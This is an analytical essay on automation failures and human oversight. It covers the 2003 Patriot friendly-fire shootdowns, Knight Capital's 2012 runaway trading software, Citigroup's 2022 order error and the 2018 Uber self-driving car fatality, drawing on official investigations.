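Hawley also disagreed with CENTCOM about what the radar had detected. CENTCOM concluded that the crews had mistaken White's jet for a missile. Hawley described the error the same way in 2007, but ten years later he wrote that electromagnetic interference had produced a false track where there was no missile. The interceptor, which uses its own seeker in the last stage of flight, searched for the nonexistent missile and found the F/A-18.

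The public evidence does not settle the matter. Hawley's later version explains how anyone could confuse a jet with a much faster ballistic missile, which CENTCOM's summary did not. If he is right, the agreement between the two batteries may have been weak evidence of a missile, because interference could have affected both.

### Where the inquiries differ on blame

CENTCOM's public explanation of the Tornado's loss emphasized the plane's failed identification friend or foe (IFF) unit. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), from American Forces Press Service, reported CENTCOM's conclusion that the failure had led the Patriot system to misidentify the plane. CENTCOM found that the Patriot crew had followed the rules and had not been negligent, and nobody was charged or disciplined.

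The RAF Board agreed about the IFF and the crew's compliance with the rules, but it listed eight areas of contributory factors, most of which concerned Patriot or the way the Army used it. The defence minister Caplin (2004) told Parliament that there was no single cause, and named the broad criteria and the rules of engagement alongside the failed IFF. Each country's public account could be expected to favour its own side, but the British one is more persuasive because it gives reasons for each factor and includes faults in the RAF's own equipment and instructions. The American press account is only a few paragraphs long, so CENTCOM's investigators may have been more critical of Patriot than that account indicates.

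In the F/A-18 case, CENTCOM said no disciplinary action was warranted, despite the violated procedures. Hawley reported that an Army board of inquiry nonetheless recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the engagement after launch, because the board thought he had enough evidence to do so. Hawley called this hindsight bias and thought the reprimand unwarranted, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. If White's father was right about the timing, the director had less than 10 seconds to recognise the mistake and act on it. White's father, a former combat pilot, said he did not hold the soldiers responsible.

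The Defense Science Board looked beyond the individual crews. It considered Patriot's missile defence a substantial success, because the batteries had engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none did any damage. It also described three shortfalls. Mode 4 IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and the Board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Air defence systems did not share information well enough, so a battery could be "very much alone". Patriot's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack, which its crews did not face in Iraq.

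Only a summary of the Defense Science Board's report is public, and the full version is classified. The summary acknowledges that there was often too little data to identify the exact causes. But both it and the RAF's account describe poor communication and excessive trust in the software, so it is hard to attribute the Tornado's loss to a broken IFF unit alone.

### Nine missiles and 41,000 sorties

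Patriot units made 11 engagements in the war, and two of them (18%) were against friendly aircraft. Even a system that correctly identifies almost everything it tracks can have this high a share of mistaken engagements if real targets are rare enough.

Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Suppose that Patriot and its crews wrongly engaged one friendly aircraft for every 20,000 sorties, or 0.005%. Over 41,000 sorties, that comes to about two wrongful engagements. Add the nine correct ones, and two out of 11 are wrong. With the same error rate, the share would change a great deal if there were more missiles or fewer friendly aircraft:

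| | Enemy missiles engaged | Friendly sorties | Expected wrongful engagements | Wrongful share of all engagements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 2003 | 9 | 41,000 | About 2 | 18% |
| Ten times as many missiles | 90 | 41,000 | About 2 | 2% |
| A tenth as many sorties | 9 | 4,100 | About 0.2 | 2% |

The calculation matches what happened in 2003 because its figure of one in 20,000 comes from the two losses. It is also simplified, since not every sortie passed a Patriot battery and some must have passed several. The Defense Science Board estimated that about 60 Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, which would make the error rate per observation far lower. If interference created the false track in April, the second shoot-down did not begin with a misclassified aircraft, so counting sorties is a poor way to measure that risk.

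Even so, the calculation shows why "trust the system" was bad advice in Iraq. It might have been reasonable in a war with hundreds of incoming missiles and few friendly planes. In 2003, friendly sorties outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one, so crews had good reason to doubt an alarm even if they believed Patriot was very accurate.

### "Undisciplined automation"

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre at Fort Bliss, asked researchers how crews could stay vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". He wanted to know how the Army's air defence branch had got into a position where the two incidents were almost inevitable, not to have them reconstructed again. Hawley led the study. His team read documents from the official inquiries, interviewed people around Fort Bliss and watched crews train.

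Hawley's 2007 explanation begins with "undisciplined automation", automating tasks without properly considering the effects on the people who work with the machine. Crews had to do whatever the system could not. During design and testing, Patriot's developers paid little attention to what those leftover tasks were, whether people could do them or how to train for them. They also did not establish how reliable the system and its crew would be together.

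Operational tests showed that Patriot sometimes misclassified what its radar detected, the same weakness involved in the later deaths. Developers did not fully correct the problem in later software. They assumed that operators would compensate for it but never tested that assumption. Training and written procedures also left out the errors, so crews continued to believe that the system would not mistake an aircraft for a missile.

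The Gulf War had strengthened that belief, because the Army thought Patriot had done well against Iraq's Scuds. According to NBC News, the military and the manufacturer claimed success rates of up to 80%, but congressional auditors later found that Patriot had intercepted no more than four of 47. Hawley described a culture in which crews learned to trust the system "without question".

Training did little to correct this. Crews practised rote drills and passed evaluations based on the same drills, so they became good at routines but had little experience of ambiguous situations. The Army's board of inquiry concluded that Patriot was too lethal for crews with such limited training. The Army also tended to assign inexperienced people to key jobs in the control van and the battalion command post. Hawley argued that by the start of the war the Army had made its crews prone to automation bias.

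That term only partly fits the Tornado case, because this crew had very little else to weigh against the system's output. They had no IFF reply, no Mode 1 codes and no wider air picture. They could have waited, but little of what they could see suggested that they should. The Army had made the more serious mistake earlier, when it sent them into action without the means to check that output.

Hawley had a personal stake in this explanation. In 1992 he had written an early version of *The Human Side of Automation* that warned about Patriot's automatic mode, and he said his arguments for caution had no effect. Someone whose warnings have come true may see a neater chain of causes than there was. His study also cannot show how much each cause mattered, or whether better training alone would have saved either plane. But the Defense Science Board raised the same concerns about trust in the software.

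Hawley also criticised his own profession. He reviewed about 20 years of assessments under MANPRINT, the Army's programme for considering soldiers' abilities when designing equipment. Early assessments concentrated on things like controls and display symbols, and later ones changed little even as Patriot's crews became supervisors of a largely automatic system. When human errors appeared in tests, people often dismissed them as training problems to fix later, but mostly never fixed them. Hawley found no mention in the Patriot documents of the Vincennes disaster, which was widely discussed in the field.

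### Attempts to give crews more control

The first attempted fix came during the war and was stricter than any proposed later. After White's death, the Air Force, which had operational control of Patriot units, barred them from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for units to get permission, so the order effectively took Patriot out of use. The restriction was never tested because Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles.

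After the war, the Defense Science Board and Hawley's team recommended giving operators more control over firing. The Board wanted new software, displays and training to support this. Hawley's team wanted soldiers to make the real decisions and to have enough expertise to disagree with the system. Some changes followed quickly. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (December 2004) listed satellite radio links for battalion command posts and software to improve identification.

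The Army made a larger attempt with a software version called Post-Deployment Build 6, which it tested in 2006. The test included a new Fire Coordination Center at the battalion command post, similar in concept to the room from which an Aegis cruiser's crew fights. If the center worked, its larger team would take over the decision to fire from the two people in the van.

Hawley's team observed the preparations and the test. Soldiers completed their training events without reaching the required performance. During the test, mistaken engagements of friendly aircraft, and conditions likely to cause them, were still "all-too-frequent". Army evaluators concluded that the existing training standard did not fully prepare operators for the new software. These problems were mostly ignored in the request to release the software to units.

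Part of the difficulty was that the Army's test evaluators believed they had no authority to demand a plan for correcting training faults from the commands responsible for training. When a test reveals a fault in equipment, the programme manager has to produce such a plan, and evaluators monitor progress. Nobody had to do the same for a training fault, so it could remain on file for years.

By 2017, according to Hawley, the Army accepted that Patriot was not always right and had added oversight of firing decisions. Trainees studied incidents like those of 2003 and learned how to question the system's classifications. But training had not become much longer, and soldiers still left hands-on roles before they were truly proficient. Tests of new software still produced similar incidents, particularly when events departed from the script. Hawley gave no figures for these incidents, so it is difficult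 to judge how much the changes helped.

He argued that a system with a poorly trained crew is effectively fully automated, even if a person sits at the controls. He no longer knew what adequate training would mean for this job, because people are bad at watching for long periods and then stepping in at short notice. He still supported automatic operation against large missile attacks, which could overwhelm a crew trying to approve every shot. It is therefore risky to treat the Board's call for more human control as a general remedy.

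### Kuwait, March 2026

Twenty-three years after the Tornado's loss, Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three American F-15E fighters over Kuwait, according to CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). The shootdowns happened early on 2 March, local time, while Iran was attacking with aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones. All six crew members ejected safely, and Kuwait acknowledged the incident. CENTCOM said the cause was under investigation and did not specify what kind of weapon Kuwait's forces had used.

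Automation may have played no part in the F-15E incident. The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report in which an unnamed American official said that the pilot of a Kuwaiti F/A-18 had fired three missiles at the jets. CENTCOM declined to comment while the investigation continued. If the official was right, Patriot's classification software is irrelevant, and the first question is why a pilot misidentified three friendly aircraft.

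Other people suspected a Patriot battery. New Lines Magazine's *A 'Friendly Fire' Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) called this the general consensus and linked the incident to the dangers of AI in weapons, but acknowledged that the cause was unknown. It cited no official finding that a Patriot or any AI system was involved.

Later official and press accounts added little. The October update of the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026) listed the three F-15Es as friendly-fire losses without giving a cause. In December, Toropin's *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (2026) again attributed the losses to Kuwaiti air defences while reporting a new case, in which one American aircraft had brought down another. The Pentagon announced that it would call such events "Incorrect Targeting" instead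 of "friendly fire".

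## Knight Capital, 2012: trading software that staff could not stop

On 1 August 2012 the American brokerage firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of a fault in its trading software. The software traded 397 million shares in about 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 small customer orders. Unlike the Patriot crews in 2003, who could at least in principle stop an individual launch, Knight's staff did not approve individual trades. They saw early on that something was wrong but did not stop the program in time.

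The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, investigated and reached a settlement with Knight, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings. The settlement explains the software fault in detail, but it has much less on what people decided during the 45 minutes and does not explain how they stopped the trading.

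### How dormant code came back into use

Knight's automated order router, SMARS, was a program that decided where to send orders to buy or sell shares. Shares trade on many exchanges, and a single exchange may not have enough on offer to fill an order. SMARS took in a "parent" order and sent out smaller "child" orders until it had traded the full amount. If a customer wanted 1,000 shares, it might buy 300 on one exchange and 700 on another. Some part of the software had to count the shares already bought so that the router would stop at 1,000.

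One SMARS function, called Power Peg, had such a counter. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to an earlier point in the router's code and did not retest Power Peg. From then on, Power Peg would send child orders indefinitely if anything switched it on.

In 2012 Knight wrote new code for SMARS to let its customers take part in the Retail Liquidity Program, which the New York Stock Exchange was due to launch on 1 August. Orders for the program carried a flag, a setting that told SMARS which code to run. Knight reused the flag that had once switched on Power Peg. This was safe only if the new code had replaced the old on every server.

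Knight began installing the new code on 27 July, a few servers at a time, but a technician missed one of the eight. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second technician to check the installation, and nobody noticed the mistake. The same flag now started the new code on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth.

The SEC concluded that a simple double-check could have averted the loss. That is probably right, but missing the server was the last in a series of mistakes. If Knight had deleted Power Peg in 2003 or chosen a new flag in 2012, the technician's slip would have been much less dangerous.

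### Forty-five minutes of trading

When the market opened at 9:30 a.m., seven servers handled their orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg and sent child orders in rapid succession. Another part of Knight's system detected that the customers' orders were already complete, but it did not pass this information to SMARS.

| | SEC's figure |
|---|---|
| Customer orders that the defective code processed | 212 |
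| Child orders sent to the market | Millions |
| Completed trades | More than 4 million |
| Shares traded | More than 397 million, in 154 stocks |
| Unwanted shares held at the end | About $3.5 billion, in 80 stocks |
| Shares sold that Knight did not own | About $3.15 billion, in 74 stocks |
| Eventual loss | More than $460 million |

That is nearly 19,000 trades for each customer order, or about 1,500 trades a second. SEC (2013) described the 4 million as orders in the press release issued with the settlement, but as completed trades in the settlement itself.

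Knight traded so much that it moved prices. In 37 stocks it accounted for more than half of all trading while the price moved by more than 10%, so some other investors paid too much and others got a bargain. According to IEEE Spectrum's *"Technology Issue" Roils Stock Market*, the New York Stock Exchange cancelled trades in only six of about 148 affected stocks. The Associated Press' *Knight Capital will pay $12M for trading glitch* (2013) reports that Knight's own shares lost three-quarters of their value in two days. Getco, a rival, helped bail Knight out and merged with it in 2013.

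### The emails before the market opened

Knight had a chance to catch the fault that morning. From about 8:01 a.m., some customers' orders for trading before the official opening set off an error in SMARS. An internal system sent a group of staff 97 emails before 9:30, each with the error "Power Peg disabled".

The emails concerned different orders from the 212 that later caused the losses, but both problems came from the missed server. Knight had not designed the messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they came in. Nobody acted on them before the market opened or used them afterwards to work out what was wrong.

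The SEC argued that Knight could have prevented the loss by including these messages in its system monitoring. It did not record how many similar emails staff received on an ordinary day, so it is hard to judge how careless the staff were. People who get hundreds of routine error messages will reasonably stop opening them. But these messages named a function that Knight had abandoned nine years earlier, and they arrived on the first day of a new software release. Someone assigned to read the router's errors that morning would have had almost an hour and a half to ask why Power Peg was appearing.

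### No procedure for disconnecting

As soon as the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building in the "33 Account", which temporarily held trades that Knight's systems could not match to a customer order. The account collected trades from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the new trades were coming from.

The main monitoring tool, PMON, did not help much because it showed positions only after the trades had happened and gave no automatic alerts. It didn't display each account's limits, so whoever was watching had to know them already. It also fell behind when trading was heavy, which made its reports inaccurate that morning.

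Silver-Greenberg, Popper and de la Merced reported in *Why did flawed trade software not trigger a shutdown* that the New York Stock Exchange contacted Knight within minutes of the opening and that some of Knight's own employees sent alarmed messages to managers. Traders at other firms were baffled that the trading continued, because executives typically have a simple command that halts it at once.

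Knight had no supervisory procedures for responding to incidents. The SEC found that Knight's technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. No procedure established who had the authority to order a disconnection. Knight relied mainly on its technology team, which looked for the fault while SMARS was still trading.

If they were reluctant to disconnect, that would be easy to understand. Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, and whoever cut it off would have had to answer for the lost business if the fault turned out to be minor. In June 2026, OpenAI also had to decide whether to stop a run, and it let the run continue.

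In one attempted repair, the team made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly. Undoing the latest change is a common and often sensible response to a software fault, but the old Power Peg code was still on those servers, and incoming orders still carried the flag that activated it. As a result, more orders went through the defective code.

The SEC did not say when staff made this repair, so how much it added to the losses is uncertain. Silver-Greenberg and colleagues found that trading volume on the exchange was only 12% above average in the first minute but six times the average by 9:58. The repair may explain part of that rise. If staff had disconnected SMARS first, the same wrong diagnosis would have delayed them but caused no more unwanted trades.

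### The market-access rule

Less than two years earlier, the SEC had adopted a rule meant to prevent this kind of accident (Code of Federal Regulations, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5*, 2011). It requires a broker with direct access to an exchange to have controls "reasonably designed" to reject erroneous orders, including duplicates, and orders that would take the firm or a customer past a preset financial limit. The broker must review these controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule.

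The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), which adopted the rule, gives an example very similar to what later happened at Knight. A faulty algorithm sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If nobody notices for two minutes, it sends 120,000 orders worth $720 million. The SEC concluded that the controls had to act automatically, before an order reached the market. They also had to count orders as the firm sent them, without waiting for completed trades, because the risk could build up too quickly.

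Knight had controls on orders before they reached SMARS, but few on orders leaving it. It had no check comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it. One control blocked orders priced more than 9.5% away from the market, but it did not cover orders that arrived before the opening for use in the opening auction, which included the 212 orders. The 33 Account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could stop trading.

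Knight's staff had reviewed the firm's controls when the rule came in and decided that the controls complied. The staff mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that each one worked, but did not consider what would happen if SMARS itself malfunctioned.

Knight had an earlier incident in October 2011, when one of its trading desks kept using test data after a weekend exercise. On Monday morning the desk's system quoted prices based on that data, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight then limited that system's hours, made it stop quoting after a trade and added a check of the test data to a checklist. It did not ask whether its other systems could send mistaken orders.

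The settlement resolved the first case the SEC brought under the rule. Knight paid a $12 million penalty, less than 3% of its trading loss, and had to hire an independent consultant to review its software development and controls. The risk of such a loss had already given Knight a much stronger financial reason to prevent the accident than the fine could, which suggests that its managers had not recognised the danger.

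### A limit that needs no diagnosis

Knight's router made 1,500 trades a second, too many for anyone to check one at a time. Staff could either stop the router or look for the fault while it kept running and lost the firm about $10 million a minute on average. They were unlikely to find the fault quickly because it lay in a seven-year-old change to code that nobody used.

An automatic limit on the firm's total exposure would have avoided this problem. By the end, Knight had unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion, counting purchases and sales together. Spread evenly over 45 minutes, that is roughly $2.5 million a second:

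| Automatic limit on unmatched positions | Time to reach it at the average rate | Loss, if proportional to the position |
|---|---|---|
| $2 million (the 33 Account's actual limit) | About 1 second | About $140,000 |
| $200 million | About 80 seconds | About $14 million |
| None | Never | More than $460 million |

These figures are rough, because trading started more slowly than the average, so the limits would have taken longer to trip, and losses would not have grown in exact proportion. But even the higher limit would very probably have stopped the router long before anyone understood the fault. The software enforcing it would have needed only a running total and the ability to reject the next order. It would have worked without anyone identifying the faulty server or reading the emails.

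A trading limit has to apply to the sum of purchases and sales. Knight's purchases exceeded its sales by only about $350 million, so a limit on the difference would have missed most of the risk.

Such limits sometimes block legitimate business, and they cap a loss without preventing it. In the SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014), staff left the choice of threshold to each firm's judgement, but said that a firm should be prepared to show how its threshold meaningfully limits its exposure. Money is also unusually easy to add up, and it is less obvious what a limit should count when an AI agent might delete a company's data.

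### Citigroup, 2022, and the rules since

Ten years later, a trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell $58 million of shares and accidentally created an order for $444 billion. The Prudential Regulation Authority, one of the two British regulators that fined the firm, describes in its *Final Notice* (2024) a pop-up window with 711 warnings, only 18 of them visible without scrolling. Sixty-five of the warnings were hard blocks, which a trader cannot override. The trader overrode the rest, which were soft blocks, without having to read them all.

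According to the other regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), Citigroup's controls blocked $255 billion of the order, but the remaining $189 billion went to a trading algorithm. The algorithm sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader spotted the mistake and cancelled the order, about 15 minutes after entering it. Two monitoring teams had failed to raise the alarm. A hard block on the order's total value would have stopped the entire order. Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had one, but the London desk did not.

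The British rules in *General organisational requirements* now require a firm that trades by algorithm to have "kill functionality", meaning that it can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders. The firm must have a policy on when to use this function, and its compliance staff must always be able to reach the people who have access to it. A trading system must also switch itself off after a set number of repeated executions and stay off until a designated person turns it back on. This automatic switch-off could have stopped Power Peg without a decision by anyone at Knight.

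Firms seem to have found it easier to put technical controls in place than to assign responsibility for them. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) found that all ten trading firms had adequate controls on orders before they reached the market. But in some cases it was unclear who was responsible for those controls, and some firms still had no formal written procedure for deploying an algorithm. In February 2026, the European Union's markets regulator issued guidance because national authorities were supervising pre-trade controls, governance and testing differently (ESMA, 2026).

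## The Uber test-car death of 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds earlier. But its software kept changing how it classified her, did not predict until the last moment that she was crossing, and never braked hard. Rafaela Vasquez, the operator in the driver's seat, was looking down until about a second before the impact.

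Knight Capital's router kept trading because nothing in the software made it stop. Uber's engineers deliberately delayed their car's reaction to emergencies because they thought it might brake hard for hazards that did not exist.

The NTSB took 20 months to complete its final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), which draws on sensor records that Uber supplied and on video of the operator.

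### How the software predicted movement

The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system. The system used cameras, radars and a lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It drove only on routes Uber had mapped in advance, and Uber's cars had already travelled this one about 50,000 times.

When the sensors detected an object, the software labelled it as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", meaning unknown. It then predicted the object's path from its earlier positions and a goal that depended on the label. For example, the goal for a vehicle in a traffic lane was normally to continue along that lane. If the object's path crossed the car's own, the car would change speed or steer around the object.

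### The last 5.6 seconds

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label for Herzberg | Predicted path | What the car did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's way | Carried on |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Stationary | Carried on |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary | Carried on |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left | Carried on |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switched several times between vehicle and other | Switched between stationary and along the left lane | Carried on |
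| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | Carried on |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | Carried on |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path | Could no longer steer around her; began a one-second wait |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path | Sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown |
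| 0.02 | 39.0 | | | Vasquez took the wheel, which switched the system off |

The car slowed slightly before the alert only because it was approaching a junction where it was due to turn right. Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

### Why the car did not brake

The software had a label for pedestrians, but its designers had not allowed for people who crossed away from a crosswalk, so it assigned them no goal. It could still have predicted Herzberg's crossing from her movement, but only if it had consistently labelled her as a pedestrian. It never labelled her as one, and the NTSB did not fully explain why. Uber knew that people crossed there and elsewhere without a crosswalk, because its operators routinely encountered them and practised for them with motorised dummies.

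The software also discarded an object's movement history whenever it changed the object's label. After each change, it treated Herzberg as stationary or, if the new label lasted long enough, as moving along the left lane with the traffic.

The NTSB's measurements show roughly how useful that history would have been. When the system first detected Herzberg, she was about 10 feet from the kerb of the central median. By 3.9 seconds before impact she had just entered the left lane, which began about 20 feet from the kerb, so she was walking at roughly six feet per second. At that pace she would cross the 13.6-foot lane in 2.3 seconds and reach the car's lane 1.6 seconds before impact. The software detected her partly in that lane 1.5 seconds before impact. Extending her past movement in a straight line would have predicted the crossing when the car was 243 feet away.

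In an emergency, the car held off braking for one second while the software checked the hazard and looked for another path, or the operator took over. Uber called this wait "action suppression". Uber counted a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared (about 0.7 g) or increasing the braking faster than the system allowed. The operator got no alert when the wait began.

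If braking within the limits could still prevent the collision after the one-second wait, the car would brake as hard as the limits allowed. If not, it would sound an alert and slow down gradually, rather than brake hard to make the collision less severe. But an emergency was by definition a case in which the permitted braking was already too weak to prevent a collision, and waiting would make it even less adequate unless the hazard moved away.

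In Tempe, these three choices made one another worse. Without a movement history or a crossing goal, the software did not predict that Herzberg would be in the car's lane until she was partly in it. It then planned to steer around her as though she were standing still, but dropped that plan after 0.3 seconds. The wait used up one of the 1.2 seconds left before impact. Under Uber's braking limits, the car would have needed roughly 140 feet to stop, so it would have had to start braking about 2.3 seconds before impact. Just before that point, the software still classified Herzberg as a bicycle and predicted that she would continue along the next lane.

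### Acting while uncertain

A correct label might well have saved Herzberg, but the car could have slowed down without one. For about four seconds, the software kept changing its label for an object in or near the traffic lanes, a sign that its predictions were unreliable. But each prediction, taken alone, put the object outside the car's path, so the car kept going at about 44 mph. Easing off the accelerator would have had little downside if the object had turned out to be harmless.

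Uber had good reason to worry about false alarms, since a car that brakes hard for nothing may be hit from behind. Its test cars had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The NTSB did not say whether unnecessary braking caused any of these. It accepted that a brief delay might be technically reasonable in a system under development, but criticised Uber for combining the delay with a design that did not brake hard when a crash was unavoidable.

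The right response to uncertainty depends on which action is dangerous. Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado in 2003, because the danger came from firing, but in Tempe the danger came from the car continuing at 44 mph.

Uber later removed the wait, allowed hard braking to reduce the force of a crash, and kept an object's history when its label changed. It reported no increase in false alarms, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph, so this is weak evidence about faster roads. In Uber's simulation of the crash with software from September 2018, the car labelled Herzberg correctly and began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact.

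### Volvo's own emergency brakes

The standard XC90 had a system called City Safety that warned the driver about pedestrians and cyclists ahead and braked if the driver did not respond. It switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo and Uber gave two reasons. The systems' radars used the same frequencies, so their signals might interfere with each other. The brake unit also had no way to prioritize commands if both systems sent them.

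Volvo later simulated the crash with City Safety switched on and a driver who did nothing. It ran 20 versions with different walking speeds and crossing angles. City Safety warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before impact. In 17 versions the car missed Herzberg, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear. In the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph.

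These results may be too favourable. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. City Safety was designed to avoid or soften collisions with pedestrians at speeds up to 43 mph, and Uber's car was going slightly faster for most of the approach. But Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, tested a real XC90 on a closed course with a moving dummy that pushed a bicycle. The car either missed the dummy or slowed down significantly before hitting it. City Safety would therefore probably have prevented the collision or made it much less severe.

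Uber's software recognised the emergency only 0.2 seconds after City Safety would have started braking, so much of the difference between the two systems was in how they responded.

The radar and braking conflicts were real, but Uber and Volvo had fixed them by the time Uber resumed testing on public roads nine months after the crash. Uber had moved its radars to another frequency and worked out with Volvo which braking command should take priority. The NTSB criticised Uber for removing a layer of protection without fully replacing it.

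### The operator and her employer

With City Safety off and Uber's own braking restricted, preventing the crash depended on Vasquez. She had been instructed to watch the road with her hands hovering over the wheel and her foot over the brake. Video shows that she looked down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. Her longest look, on the same stretch of road during the previous lap, lasted 26.5 seconds. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times. The final look began six seconds before impact and lasted about five seconds.

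Vasquez told investigators she had been using the car's tablet, but its records show no interaction near the time of the crash. Her streaming account was playing a television show from 9:16 to 9:59 p.m., and the crash happened at 9:58. According to Newsday (2023), her lawyers said the show was playing on her personal phone on the passenger seat while she looked at a work messaging program on another phone on her knee. The camera recorded her putting a phone in the console before the drive, but the phone was not visible there. The NTSB concluded she had been distracted by her personal phone.

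By either account, the operator was not watching the road. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start reacting in time to prevent the crash.

Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each car. One watched the road, while the other used a laptop to record unusual events. Uber then made recording easier by installing a tablet, and it gave both jobs to one person, which let it run more cars. In Skitka's experiment on automation bias, a second crew member did not reduce errors, so a second person might not have spotted Herzberg either. But a colleague in the next seat might well have discouraged Vasquez from looking at a phone.

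Uber also had a camera facing the operator but rarely checked the video, and usually did so only after someone reported a possible violation. Uber still caught 18 operators breaking its phone ban between April 2017 and February 2018, retraining nine and dismissing nine. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone at Uber had reviewed video of Vasquez, who had driven the route 73 times and received a performance award in late 2017. Uber's self-driving division had more than 1,000 staff but no safety department. Its head of operations also served as safety manager, despite having no experience in that field.

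### Who should come first in the list of causes?

The NTSB named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause and listed the failures of Uber and Arizona as contributing factors.

| Finding | Whose conduct | The NTSB's words |
|---|---|---|
| Probable cause | Vasquez | "the failure of the vehicle operator to monitor the driving environment" and the system, because she was "visually distracted throughout the trip by her personal cell phone" |
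| Contributing factor | Uber | "inadequate safety risk assessment procedures" |
| Contributing factor | Uber | "ineffective oversight of vehicle operators" |
| Contributing factor | Uber | "lack of adequate mechanisms for addressing operators' automation complacency" |
| Contributing factor | Herzberg | "the impaired pedestrian's crossing of N. Mill Avenue outside a crosswalk" |
| Contributing factor | Arizona's transport department | "insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing" |

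The NTSB attributed all three of Uber's failures to the company's "inadequate safety culture". Safety culture here means how the company weighed safety against other goals in practice. The NTSB called Herzberg impaired because tests found a high level of methamphetamine in her blood.

The best argument for naming Vasquez first is that she was there to catch the software's mistakes, and she probably could have caught this one. The prosecutor said she had "one job and one job only", according to Newsday. She knew that Uber banned phones. People find it hard to keep watching a reliable machine, which may explain a wandering mind, but it is a weaker excuse for a television show that started before the car reached a public road.

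Marc Green, who writes about human error in accidents, argues in *Death By Uber 4* that Uber had far more time and knowledge than Vasquez to prevent the crash, yet removed the second operator. Vasquez's lapse was predictable, since the NTSB said that people are very poor at monitoring automation. Green thinks investigators tend to blame the last person who could have changed the outcome. He also points out that the NTSB's list of causes omits the software's faults, though the body of its report covers them at length. Someone who read only the list would not learn that the car had detected Herzberg and delayed braking.

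Green goes further and doubts that an attentive driver would necessarily have avoided the crash. The NTSB's estimate is more convincing because it is based on the car's recorded position, braking tests and a check of what was visible from the driver's seat at night.

Board members criticised Uber. They approved the probable cause 3–0, but Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver* reports that the chairman, Robert Sumwalt, called the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by an organisation that had not put safety first. The board addressed all six of its recommendations to companies, governments or their associations.

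The finding about Vasquez accurately describes the last chance to prevent the crash, but it is a poor guide to preventing the next one. Uber had already caught 18 operators using phones, so replacing one operator with another would not have removed the risk. The wording also affects how people assign blame. Newsday's report of her sentencing changed "probable cause" to "the main cause".

Arizona prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. They charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020, as Shepardson reported. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. Her lawyer had asked for six months of unsupervised probation, arguing that Uber should share the blame because putting her in the car alone was bound to lead to a crash eventually.

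### What happened to the recommendations

The NTSB asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) to require safety assessments from companies testing self-driving cars on public roads, and to evaluate each one. At the time, the assessments were voluntary and NHTSA did not evaluate them. Only 16 companies had submitted one, while 62 had permits to test in California alone. An NTSB investigator said some "read like marketing brochures", according to The Truth About Cars' *Regulators, Mount Up* (2019).

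NHTSA declined, saying that developers did not agree on how to evaluate such information and that voluntary disclosure was the quickest route to transparency and safety (NHTSA, 2020). The lack of agreed measures was a real difficulty, as the NTSB had acknowledged. But it was a stronger argument against setting a pass mark than against requiring a plan, because a regulator can ask how a company will keep its operators attentive without knowing how to score the software's vision.

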